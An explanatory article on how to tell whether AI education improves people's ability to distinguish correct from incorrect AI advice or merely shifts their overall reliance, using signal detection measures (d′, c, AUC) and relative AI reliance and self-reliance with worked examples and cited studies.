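# Does AI education improve judgement or only shift trust? Measuring discrimination separately from overall reliance

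## What does it mean for AI education to improve reliance?

AI education is teaching meant to improve how people use artificial intelligence. It ranges from a one-line warning beside a chatbot's answer to a full workshop, and includes practice sessions in which learners find out after each answer whether the AI was right. Much of it concerns advice from AI, which is often right and sometimes wrong. A doctor given a suggested diagnosis, a student given a worked solution, or a buyer given a price estimate must decide whether to accept it.

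*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out the usual case for teaching people about AI. Many users do not know how AI output goes wrong. For instance, a language model can give an explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Published test scores help little, since everyday users cannot tell what 85% on a benchmark means for their own question. If people learn what a system can and cannot do, they should make better decisions about when to rely on it.

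That may well be true, but the argument has a gap. Someone who learns that AI makes mistakes can get better at spotting them, or can simply accept less of its advice, good advice included. A course that shows off what AI does well can have the opposite effect, with people accepting more of everything. All of these responses change behaviour after the course, but only getting better at spotting mistakes is an improvement in judgement.

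### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that research on AI advice still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, where people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. They can measure reliance by counting how often people accept or reject the AI's advice.

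Trust and reliance can easily diverge. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but follows the recommendation because it still looks like the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

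Lee and See are also a standard source for the idea that trust in a system should match what it can do. They call this match "calibration" and credit the concept to earlier work, including a 1987 paper by Muir. They had autopilots and factory controllers in mind. In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. In Lee and See's terms, the crew showed overtrust (trust above the system's capability) and the operators showed distrust (trust below it).

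They also described a less discussed property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between higher and lower capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one about equally, even if their average level of trust is sensible. A similar distinction, between how much people trust overall and how well they tell good from bad, applies to single pieces of advice.

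### The four outcomes

A piece of advice is either correct or incorrect, and the person either accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Good outcome | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Over-reliance | Good outcome |

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses the two error terms in this sense, and adds that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance although researchers study it less. It can also be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counted both in teams of people answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while incorrect advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. (Those rates take account of the person's own first answer, a refinement that the simple table leaves out.)

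The literature uses these terms slightly inconsistently. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for a different quantity, measured across a whole batch of advice. In this sense, a person over-relies when they accept a larger share of the advice than the AI gets right, such as accepting 90% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time. The difference between the two meanings matters below.

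Ideally a person would stay in the two good cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines "appropriate reliance" along these lines, drawing on a definition that goes back to *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). A person relies appropriately when they can discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and act on the difference. A junior doctor might see that a suggested diagnosis is wrong and still go along with it, out of haste or because overruling the system means paperwork. Counts of accepted and rejected advice therefore capture discrimination only as far as people act on it.

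Older work on automation often defined appropriate reliance by results. Schemmer and colleagues describe one such view, in which it is appropriate for a person who is right 50% of the time to always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. This policy is hard to fault, but a person who follows it does not discriminate between good and bad advice, so their reliance cannot be evidence that a course taught them to do so.

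A course can improve discrimination only if the AI's errors have a pattern and the course gets learners to see it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors are random, nobody can discriminate, and the best policy is to always accept the advice or always reject it, depending on whether the AI or the human is right more often. A course can then change only the general level of acceptance.

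### Two courses compared

Suppose a group of people receives 100 correct and 100 incorrect pieces of advice. Real systems are usually right more often, but an even split keeps the arithmetic simple, and experimenters sometimes use one. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, chose test items so that the AI was right exactly half the time. Some of the group then take course A and the others course B.

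| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 62% | 70% |
| Incorrect advice accepted (over-reliance) | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Correct advice rejected (under-reliance) | 20% | 38% | 30% |
| All advice accepted | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Before training, these people accept 80% of correct advice and 60% of incorrect advice, a gap of 20 points. After Course B, they accept 70% of correct advice and 30% of incorrect advice, which doubles the gap to 40 points. They are warier than before and reject more correct advice, but they have also become much better at telling the two kinds of advice apart.

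Course A widens the gap from 20 points to 24, but it mainly made people more suspicious and barely changed their judgement. In signal detection theory, each piece of advice seems more or less convincing, and a person accepts whatever clears a certain bar. Correct advice tends to seem a bit more convincing than incorrect advice, with a lot of overlap. If the person only raises the bar, both acceptance rates fall, usually by different amounts, because each fall depends on how much advice of that kind was near the bar. A drop from 80% and 60% to 62% and 38% is very close to what a higher bar alone would produce. The theory measures discrimination (d′) separately from the position of the bar (c).

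### How single measures mislead

Suppose the evaluators had only a trust questionnaire, and average trust fell by the same amount after courses A and B. A school that wanted more scepticism would call both courses a success, while a company that wanted staff to embrace its new tool would call both a failure. In either case, the evaluators would treat the courses as equivalent, because ratings of general trust don't show which advice each person took.

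Experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Behaviour can also change while ratings stay about the same. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with AI advice, and for half of them the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 39% of the time with highlighting and 30% without. Average trust was 4.4 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

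Where trust ratings do predict behaviour, they seem to roughly reflect how readily someone accepts advice, more than how well they discriminate between correct and incorrect advice. In the same experiment, people with higher trust were more likely to switch to correct advice and also more likely to give up a correct answer for incorrect advice, though both associations were small. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) found that higher trust went with larger gains from correct advice and larger losses from incorrect advice in four image-classification experiments with 131 people. Even the link between trust and accepting advice is not dependable. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures under one condition (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

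Total acceptance does measure behaviour, but it also fails to separate the two courses, since both lower it from 70% to 50%. It can even make them look better than they are. Half the advice in the example is correct, so acceptance of 50% matches the AI's accuracy, and by the batch-level definition both courses have eliminated over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues show that such a match does not guarantee good decisions. In their example, an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person accepts seven, so acceptance and accuracy are both 70%. If the person accepts the seven correct recommendations, every final decision is right. If the person instead accepts all three incorrect recommendations and only four of the correct ones, 40% of the decisions are right.

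Over-reliance alone can't show whether a course improved judgement, because a course that only taught "never accept anything from an AI" would bring it to zero. It is probably the most tempting of the three measures to use alone, because many courses aim to teach people to catch the AI's mistakes. Course A cuts over-reliance from 60% to 38%, and course B cuts it to 30%. An evaluator who saw only these figures would report that graduates of both courses had learned to catch errors, and that B had taught this somewhat better. But while graduates of course A reject 22 more of every 100 pieces of incorrect advice than before, they also reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of correct advice. Course B does better on both counts, with 30 more rejections of incorrect advice and 10 more of correct advice.

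Overall acceptance of AI advice has changed in practice without any gain in discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers hoped the extra detail would help people accept correct advice and overrule incorrect advice. Instead, acceptance of both rose, from 69.8% to 74.7% for correct advice and from 58.1% to 64.2% for incorrect advice. The study changed a screen rather than teaching a course, and it increased acceptance where course A reduced it, but in both cases acceptance of correct and incorrect advice moved in the same direction.

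The whole shift came from cases where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. Mishra and colleagues had designed the task so that agreement was no sign that the advice was correct, with the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants apparently still took agreement as confirmation, and their acceptance of incorrect advice in those cases rose from 62.5% to 75%. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. Even a clear rise would not have shown better judgement, because the AI was right more often than the average participant, so following it more often would raise accuracy anyway. One explanation the researchers offer is that the extra verdicts told people how the system had reached its advice but gave them no new evidence about the car. A lesson on how AI works could have the same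 weakness if it gives learners nothing to check a particular answer against.

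## How does signal detection theory separate discrimination from response bias?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people make yes-or-no decisions from imperfect evidence. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and researchers now use it to study memory, medical tests and machine-learning systems. It starts from the fact that a score such as "percentage correct" mixes how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart with how readily they say yes.

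Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) illustrates the difference between discrimination and response bias with a memory test. People study some faces, then see them mixed with an equal number of new ones and call each face "old" or "new". A balanced participant gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new faces right. A participant who is eager to say "old" calls 98% of the old faces "old", but also 50% of the new ones. The eager participant's average score is only 74%, which looks like a worse memory. According to the theory, the two memories are equally good, and the eager participant is just more willing to say "old".

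### Two curves and a cut-off

If researchers could plot the distribution of how convincing advice felt, they would see two overlapping humps, one for incorrect advice and, further to the right, one for correct advice. In the simplest version of the model, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, which is used as the unit of distance.

A cut-off on the horizontal axis marks how right advice must feel for someone to accept it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the curve for correct advice that lies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share of the curve for incorrect advice. In this model, people accept wrong advice because that particular advice felt right enough, and no mistakes come from random guessing.

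We can't observe the curves or the cut-off, but we can work out their relative positions from H and F. To do this, we use the z-transform, which turns a proportion into a distance measured in standard deviations. If half of a curve lies above the cut-off, the curve's centre is at the cut-off, so z(0.50) = 0. If 84% of the curve lies above the cut-off, its centre is about one standard deviation above the cut-off, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion (in Excel, with NORM.S.INV).

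So z(H) is how far the centre of the correct curve lies above the cut-off, and z(F) is how far the centre of the incorrect curve lies above it. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the two centres, which is the measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and correct advice feels no different from incorrect advice. The average of z(H) and z(F) is how far the midpoint between the curves lies above the cut-off. Reversing its sign gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint, which is the measure of response bias:

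c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means a strict cut-off and reluctance to accept, and a negative c means readiness to accept. In the memory test, the balanced participant has z-scores of about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0. The eager participant has z-scores of about 2 and 0, so d′ is again 2.0 but c is −1.

### Courses A and B in the model

The same arithmetic separates the two imaginary courses. Course A's acceptance rates of 62% and 38% are whole-number versions of 61.6% and 38.4%, the exact result of a higher cut-off alone. (The whole numbers themselves give a d′ of 0.61.)

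| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 80% | 60% | 0.842 | 0.253 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| **After course A** | 61.6% | 38.4% | 0.295 | −0.295 | 0.59 | 0 |
| **After course B** | 70% | 30% | 0.524 | −0.524 | 1.05 | 0 |

Before training, the curves are 0.59 apart and the cut-off sits 0.55 below the midpoint, so people accept advice readily. Course A moves the cut-off up to the midpoint but leaves the distance between the curves unchanged. Course B also moves the cut-off to the midpoint, but it increases the distance between the curves to 1.05. The courses therefore have the same effect on c and differ only in their effect on d′.

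The model can't show why c changed. Graduates of course A may hold advice to a higher standard, or all advice, good and bad, may seem less convincing to them than before. Either would produce the same acceptance rates. This hardly matters for evaluating the course, since neither is a gain in discrimination, but it means the change in c may not reflect a deliberate strategy.

Many studies instead report the raw difference H − F, often called "discernment". It is simpler, but it changes when only the cut-off moves. Course A widens it from 20 points to about 23 with no change in d′. If a much harsher course pushed c up to 1.5 and also left d′ at 0.59, people would accept 11.4% of correct advice and 3.6% of incorrect advice, and the difference would shrink to under 8 points. An evaluator would report a small gain in discernment from course A and a serious loss from the harsher one, although neither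 course changed how well people could tell good advice from bad.

Wixted argues that every measure built from a single pair of rates, such as H − F, depends on theory, and that the alternatives to d′ usually assume an all-or-nothing signal, as if a person either recognises a face or doesn't. That seems a poor description of how people weigh advice, which can be more or less convincing.

### The ROC curve and confidence ratings

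On a graph with H on the vertical axis and F on the horizontal, one person's results are a single point. If that person's cut-off moves from very strict to very lenient while d′ stays fixed, the point traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from the bottom left corner, where they accept nothing, to the top right, where they accept everything. The curve is a straight diagonal when d′ is zero. As d′ rises, it bows further towards the top left corner, where a person would accept all the correct advice and none of the incorrect. The group's results before training and after course A are two points on the same curve, while course B moves the group to a higher curve. H − F is the vertical gap between a point and the diagonal. This gap is widest in the middle of the curve and closes at both ends, so a change of cut-off alone can widen or narrow it.

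The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes discrimination in one number, from 0.5 for none to 1 for perfect. It is the chance that a random piece of correct advice feels more convincing than a random piece of incorrect advice. For normal distributions with equal spread, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of the z-transform, turns a distance back into a proportion. This gives 0.66 before training and after course A, and 0.77 after course B.

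Accept-or-reject answers give only one point on the curve, so researchers must assume the shape of the rest. If people instead rate advice from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 6 ("definitely right"), researchers can compute H and F counting only a 6 as acceptance, then counting a 5 or a 6, and so on. The five possible cut-offs give five points from the same answers.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used ratings in this way. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Comparing their agreement with 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores gave an AUC of 0.77, about the level of course B. This probably slightly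 overstates how well the experts would detect an AI's natural errors, because the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and natural errors may not all be verifiable that way.

### Unequal spreads, extreme rates and sampling error

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves have the same spread. If they don't, a change of cut-off can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the standard deviation of how convincing advice feels is 1.25 times as large for correct advice as for incorrect advice. A stricter cut-off that lowered acceptance of incorrect advice from 60% to 38.4% would then raise the calculated d′ from 0.59 to about 0.70, although discrimination had not changed. If the standard deviation for correct advice were instead 0.8 times as large, the same shift would lower d′ to about 0.45.

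Real data often have unequal spreads. The measure d_a allows for this, and the AUC needs few assumptions about the shape of the curves. Both work best with several points on the ROC curve, which is a practical reason to collect ratings. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) uses how quickly people answer to correct for unequal spreads.

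Another problem is that d′ can't be calculated for people who accept all the correct advice or none of the incorrect advice, because the z-score of 0 or 1 is infinite. The usual fix is to move the rate slightly away from 0 or 1. Wixted replaces a perfect hit rate with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of items, so 25 out of 25 becomes 0.98. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, instead uses (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1) and the equivalent for false alarms, and applies this to every rate, not just extreme ones. In simulations, this rule gives less biased estimates of d′, though they tend to be too low. If many people have extreme rates, Wixted prefers fixing the test, which may be too easy or too short.

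These corrections can also create differences that aren't there. A person whose course taught them never to accept anything from an AI would accept no items on any test. With 10 correct and 10 incorrect items, both corrected acceptance rates are 0.5/11 and d′ is zero, as it should be. With 180 correct and 20 incorrect items, the rates become 0.3% and 2.4%, and d′ is −0.79, as if the person preferred incorrect advice.

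Even without extreme rates, d′ is an estimate from a limited number of answers. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is approximately:

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(zH)²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ φ(zF)²) ]

Here n₁ is the number of correct items and n₂ the number of incorrect ones. H(1 − H)/n₁ is the ordinary sampling variance of a proportion, which is also used to calculate the margin of error in an opinion poll. φ(z(H)) is the height of the bell curve at z(H), and dividing by its square converts the variance from units of proportion into units of z. The curve is low in its tails, so when H is close to 0 or 1, a small error in the rate becomes a large error in z. The other term is the same calculation for incorrect advice, and the two are added because they come from separate items.

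With 100 items of each kind, the standard error of d′ is 0.19 both before training and after course B. Course B raises d′ by 0.46. If the two sets of answers are independent, that gain has a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.98. So even if a course doubled the gap between the acceptance rates, its gain in d′ could fail a conventional significance test with 200 answers before training and 200 after.

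Discrimination is harder to estimate precisely when the AI is usually right, because there are few errors to test people on. With 180 correct items and 20 incorrect ones, the standard error before training rises from 0.19 to 0.30, and adding more correct items could not reduce it below 0.28.

The formula also treats all the answers as coming from one person with a single H and F, so pooling a group's answers can distort d′. The balanced and eager participants in the memory test each have a d′ of 2.0, but their average rates, 91% and 33%, give a d′ of only 1.78. A course that only made people's cut-offs more alike could therefore raise the pooled d′. Regression versions of the model avoid this by giving each person their own cut-off.

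### Three tasks with the same name

Papers about AI apply signal detection theory to quite different tasks, so d′ and c values from one task can't replace those from another.

| Task | The signal | A hit | A false alarm | Positive c means reluctance to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging the world** | For example, an image is AI-made | Calling an AI-made image AI-made | Calling a real photograph AI-made | Call images AI-made |
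| **Judging the advice** | The AI's advice is correct | Accepting correct advice | Accepting incorrect advice | Accept advice |
| **Overseeing a system** | The AI's output contains an error | Reporting a real error | Reporting an error in a sound output | Report errors |

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measures judgement about the world, in this case whether a face is real or AI-generated. People caught 84.7% of the AI-made faces and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the real photographs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% but also flagged 68.2% of the real ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for people and 1.3 for the model, with c near zero for people and about −1.1 for the model. Among people, d′ fell with age while c stayed near zero from the 20s to the 60s. Lessons in spotting fake images might well raise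 this kind of d′, but they would not necessarily help anyone decide when to accept an AI's advice, because the task contains no advice.

Participants in the study of AI teammates also judge the world, and the signal is an AI teammate. The study leaves "not sure" answers out of the calculation and reports bias as β, an older measure equal to e raised to the power c × d′, with a neutral value of 1. When discrimination is poor, d′ is close to zero, so β is close to 1 even if answers strongly favour one option. In that case, c is the safer measure.

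Judging the advice is the task that matters most for AI education. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, with correct advice as the signal. They counted only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's own answer, the same starting point as in relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In those cases people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. (In four of the datasets nobody had recorded a first answer, so the researchers estimated acceptance by comparison with a group that had no AI.)

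A c of +0.6 means a marked reluctance to accept the AI's advice, whereas other reports find that people accept most of what an AI tells them. Much of this difference can come from how studies count acceptance. People who already agree with the AI don't have to change their minds to accept its advice, so a study that counts those cases as acceptance will find a higher acceptance rate and a lower c, even for the same people.

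Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI in high-risk settings. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. In their account, sensitivity is how well the overseer detects errors, and response bias is the overseer's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

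Inaccuracy is easier to score than unfairness. If an AI misreads a scan, a biopsy may later show the error. But nobody can count hits and false alarms for unfairness until somebody chooses a standard of fairness. The same judgements could therefore give an overseer a high d′ under one standard and a low d′ under another.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes error detection from a more demanding aim that requires appropriate reliance. An overseer who flagged everything would catch every error but also flag every correct output, so their d′ would be zero.

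If an overseer must accept or reject every output, oversight and judging advice are the same behaviour under different labels. Switching labels reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′. Before training, the group in the example has a c of −0.55 when correct advice is the signal. When errors are the signal, a hit is a rejection of incorrect advice (40%) and a false alarm is a rejection of correct advice (20%), so c is +0.55 and d′ is still 0.59. The same group could therefore be called "liberal", meaning ready to accept advice, or "conservative", meaning slow to report errors. A warning that makes people more suspicious raises c if correct advice is the signal and lowers it if errors are.

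A paper can label the signal differently from the work it follows. Berger and colleagues follow Langer and colleagues in treating advice-taking as signal detection, but they define correct advice as the signal, so a positive c in their results means reluctance to accept advice.

### Similar performance with different biases

An experiment with 290 people in the UK found a change in response bias that accuracy scores did not reveal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets included misleading words that could make an absent theme seem present. A control group worked alone. Other groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations came by themselves, with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations.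 Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, a design the researchers call hypothesis-driven.

Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but c did. Compared with the control group, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools. In the group without recommendations it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. So people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. In the two groups with a plain or an explained recommendation, c also fell from the ten practice trials, which came with feedback, to the ten test trials, which did not.

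Participants judge whether a theme is present, with an AI's help, and a hit is finding a theme that is really there. A lower c therefore means more readiness to say "present", whether or not the AI recommended that answer. It doesn't measure readiness to accept advice, and the experiment can't by itself show over-reliance. The control group's c was also well above zero, at 1.16, so a drop of 0.34 leaves people less cautious but still cautious overall, although Benk and Miller describe recommendations as pushing people towards a liberal bias.

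Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on c. The researchers conclude that expertise does not protect people from shifts in c. This may be right, but the participants were lay people who varied in their knowledge of word puzzles, not trained professionals.

The finding that d′ did not differ is also uncertain, because ten trials per phase give only a rough d′ for each person and could easily miss a modest difference between groups. All the groups improved between practice and test, and the hypothesis-driven group improved most. It also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

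### The cues set a limit

People need some cue that separates correct advice from incorrect advice, however good their training. Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for monitoring AI. The relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. Training can help people notice and interpret cues, but whether cues are available depends on the system and its interface, for example on its alerts, explanations and estimates of uncertainty.

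An AI's stated confidence is an obvious cue, and it can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It has high metacognitive sensitivity if it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. An AI that is right 66% of the time and states 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to accept.

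In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters to users. They had 110 people watch coloured dots drift down a screen for three seconds and say which colour was most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds before learning the right answer. Each did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The researchers measured each AI's metacognitive sensitivity as an AUC, which here is the chance that the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one.

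| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people were about as accurate as the AI, which they could have achieved by copying it. They did 12 points better than the AI when its confidence was highly informative, although the AI was no more accurate than before. An AI that was right 55% of the time, about as often as the participants on their own, led to final decisions as good as those made with the best of the AIs that were right 66% of the time, because participants could tell from its confidence when to follow it.

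Li and Steyvers report final accuracy, not how well people discriminated, but their AUC values imply a ceiling on d′. On the equal-spread model, someone who relies only on the AI's confidence can't achieve a higher d′ than the confidence itself has. The ceiling is zero for an AUC of 0.50, about 1.0 for 0.76 and about 3.3 for 0.99. With the AI whose AUC is 0.76, people could not quite reach Course B's d′ of 1.05 unless they also knew something about the question or about the kinds of question that the AI gets wrong.

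## What do relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure?

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are two percentages that describe what people do when an AI disagrees with them. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, and many studies of AI advice now report them rather than d′ and c. In tasks with two possible answers, a short calculation converts one pair into the other.

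### The two-step task

Both percentages require a task in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge, and first used it to study advice from other people.

The first answer shows roughly what the person would have done without the AI. If a doctor and an AI both correctly diagnose flu, and we have only the doctor's final answer, we can't tell whether the doctor recognised good advice or already thought it was flu. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an AI talked a doctor out of a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have been wrong anyway.

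A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight sequences. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the AI confirms the first answer. If all three answers are the same, there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer differs from the other two, the person followed neither.

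Suppose 20 people each answer 20 two-choice questions, which makes 400 cases. In 180 cases the person's first answer and the AI are both right, and in 70 they are both wrong. The other 150 cases are disagreements:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 60 |
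| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 10 |

RAIR takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and asks how often the person switched. RSR takes the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and asks how often the person held firm:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 40/100 = 40%

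RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 40/50 = 80%

Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together the "appropriateness of reliance". They don't expect anyone to reach 100% on both, because some AI errors have no pattern to spot. Under a separate criterion, they count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone.

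The two percentages involve different kinds of judgement. To score on RAIR, people have to accept something they didn't know, while to score on RSR they only have to keep an answer they already have. For RAIR, Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has only ever seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The AI answers "dog" and highlights part of the picture, and the child has to work out whether a dog could be that small.

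### Converting to d′ and c

When a question has two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Among disagreements, then, RAIR is the hit rate and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Since z(1 − RSR) is the same as −z(RSR), the formulas for d′ and c become:

d′ = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

c = ½[z(RSR) − z(RAIR)]

Berger and colleagues defined hits and false alarms the same way in their reanalysis of ten datasets. In the example, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.80) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.59 and c is +0.55. These people have some ability to tell good advice from bad but are reluctant to change their minds.

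d′ rises whenever RAIR and RSR both rise, and falls whenever both fall. If one rises and the other falls, the cut-off has moved, and d′ may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Suppose some colleagues of the 20 people take course C, which encourages them to use AI more, and others take course D, which teaches them to recognise its mistakes. Everyone starts from the same results, and neither course changes their first answers.

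| | Before training | After course C | After course D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RAIR** | 40% | 62% | 52% |
| **RSR** | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| **d′** | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| **c** | +0.55 | 0 | +0.52 |

Course C changes little except how readily people accept advice, while Course D nearly doubles d′ and leaves c about the same. But Course C produces the larger rise in RAIR, so an evaluator who reported only RAIR would prefer it.

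Adding RAIR and RSR gives a quick check for discrimination without z-scores. People who accept advice regardless of whether it is correct have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%, however readily they accept advice overall. The amount by which the total exceeds 100% is the difference score, H − F. This score works for spotting a complete lack of discrimination, but it is weaker as a measure of change because, as described earlier, it can change when only the cut-off does.

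In an experiment reported in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and one group saw ChatGPT-written explanations of the AI's verdicts. When this group had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, both RAIR and RSR dropped significantly. A change in the cut-off for accepting advice can't lower both on its own, so the time limit seems to have made participants worse at judging the advice. They spent about 20 seconds on each review instead of 30, and Haduong and Smith attribute the drop to rushing.

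*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found the opposite pattern. People who took longer over a decision were less likely to switch to correct advice and more likely to keep a correct answer of their own. This is consistent with greater reluctance to accept advice, although discrimination may also have changed. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that people who took longer showed better judgement.

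Often only one of the two percentages changes clearly, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared explanation styles with 274 participants. Explanations with examples of similar cases were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, and no style clearly improved any form of reliance. More reliance on incorrect advice means a lower RSR, but the change in RAIR is also needed to tell whether people became less discerning or just readier to accept advice.

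Schemmer and colleagues faced the same difficulty in the hotel-review experiment described earlier. RAIR was 39% with highlighted words and 30% without (p = 0.05). RSR was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). They argue that people can't simply have been relying on the AI more, because that would have significantly reduced RSR.

Converting the averages to d′ and c gives a less definite answer. With highlighting, d′ was 0.23 instead of 0.04, and c was +0.40 instead of +0.56. A shift in c alone large enough to explain the rise in RAIR would have cut RSR to about 63%. The observed RSR was higher, but each of these rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain in d′ is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.17 if we treat the four rates as independent, so a shift in c alone remains possible.

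The accuracy results support their view better. With highlighting, participants' final answers were 2.5 points more accurate than their first answers, while without it they were 1.6 points less accurate (p = 0.02 for the difference). The AI was right on exactly half of the items, so accepting more of its advice, right or wrong, would have done little for accuracy. Highlighting therefore probably helped people discriminate a little between correct and incorrect advice.

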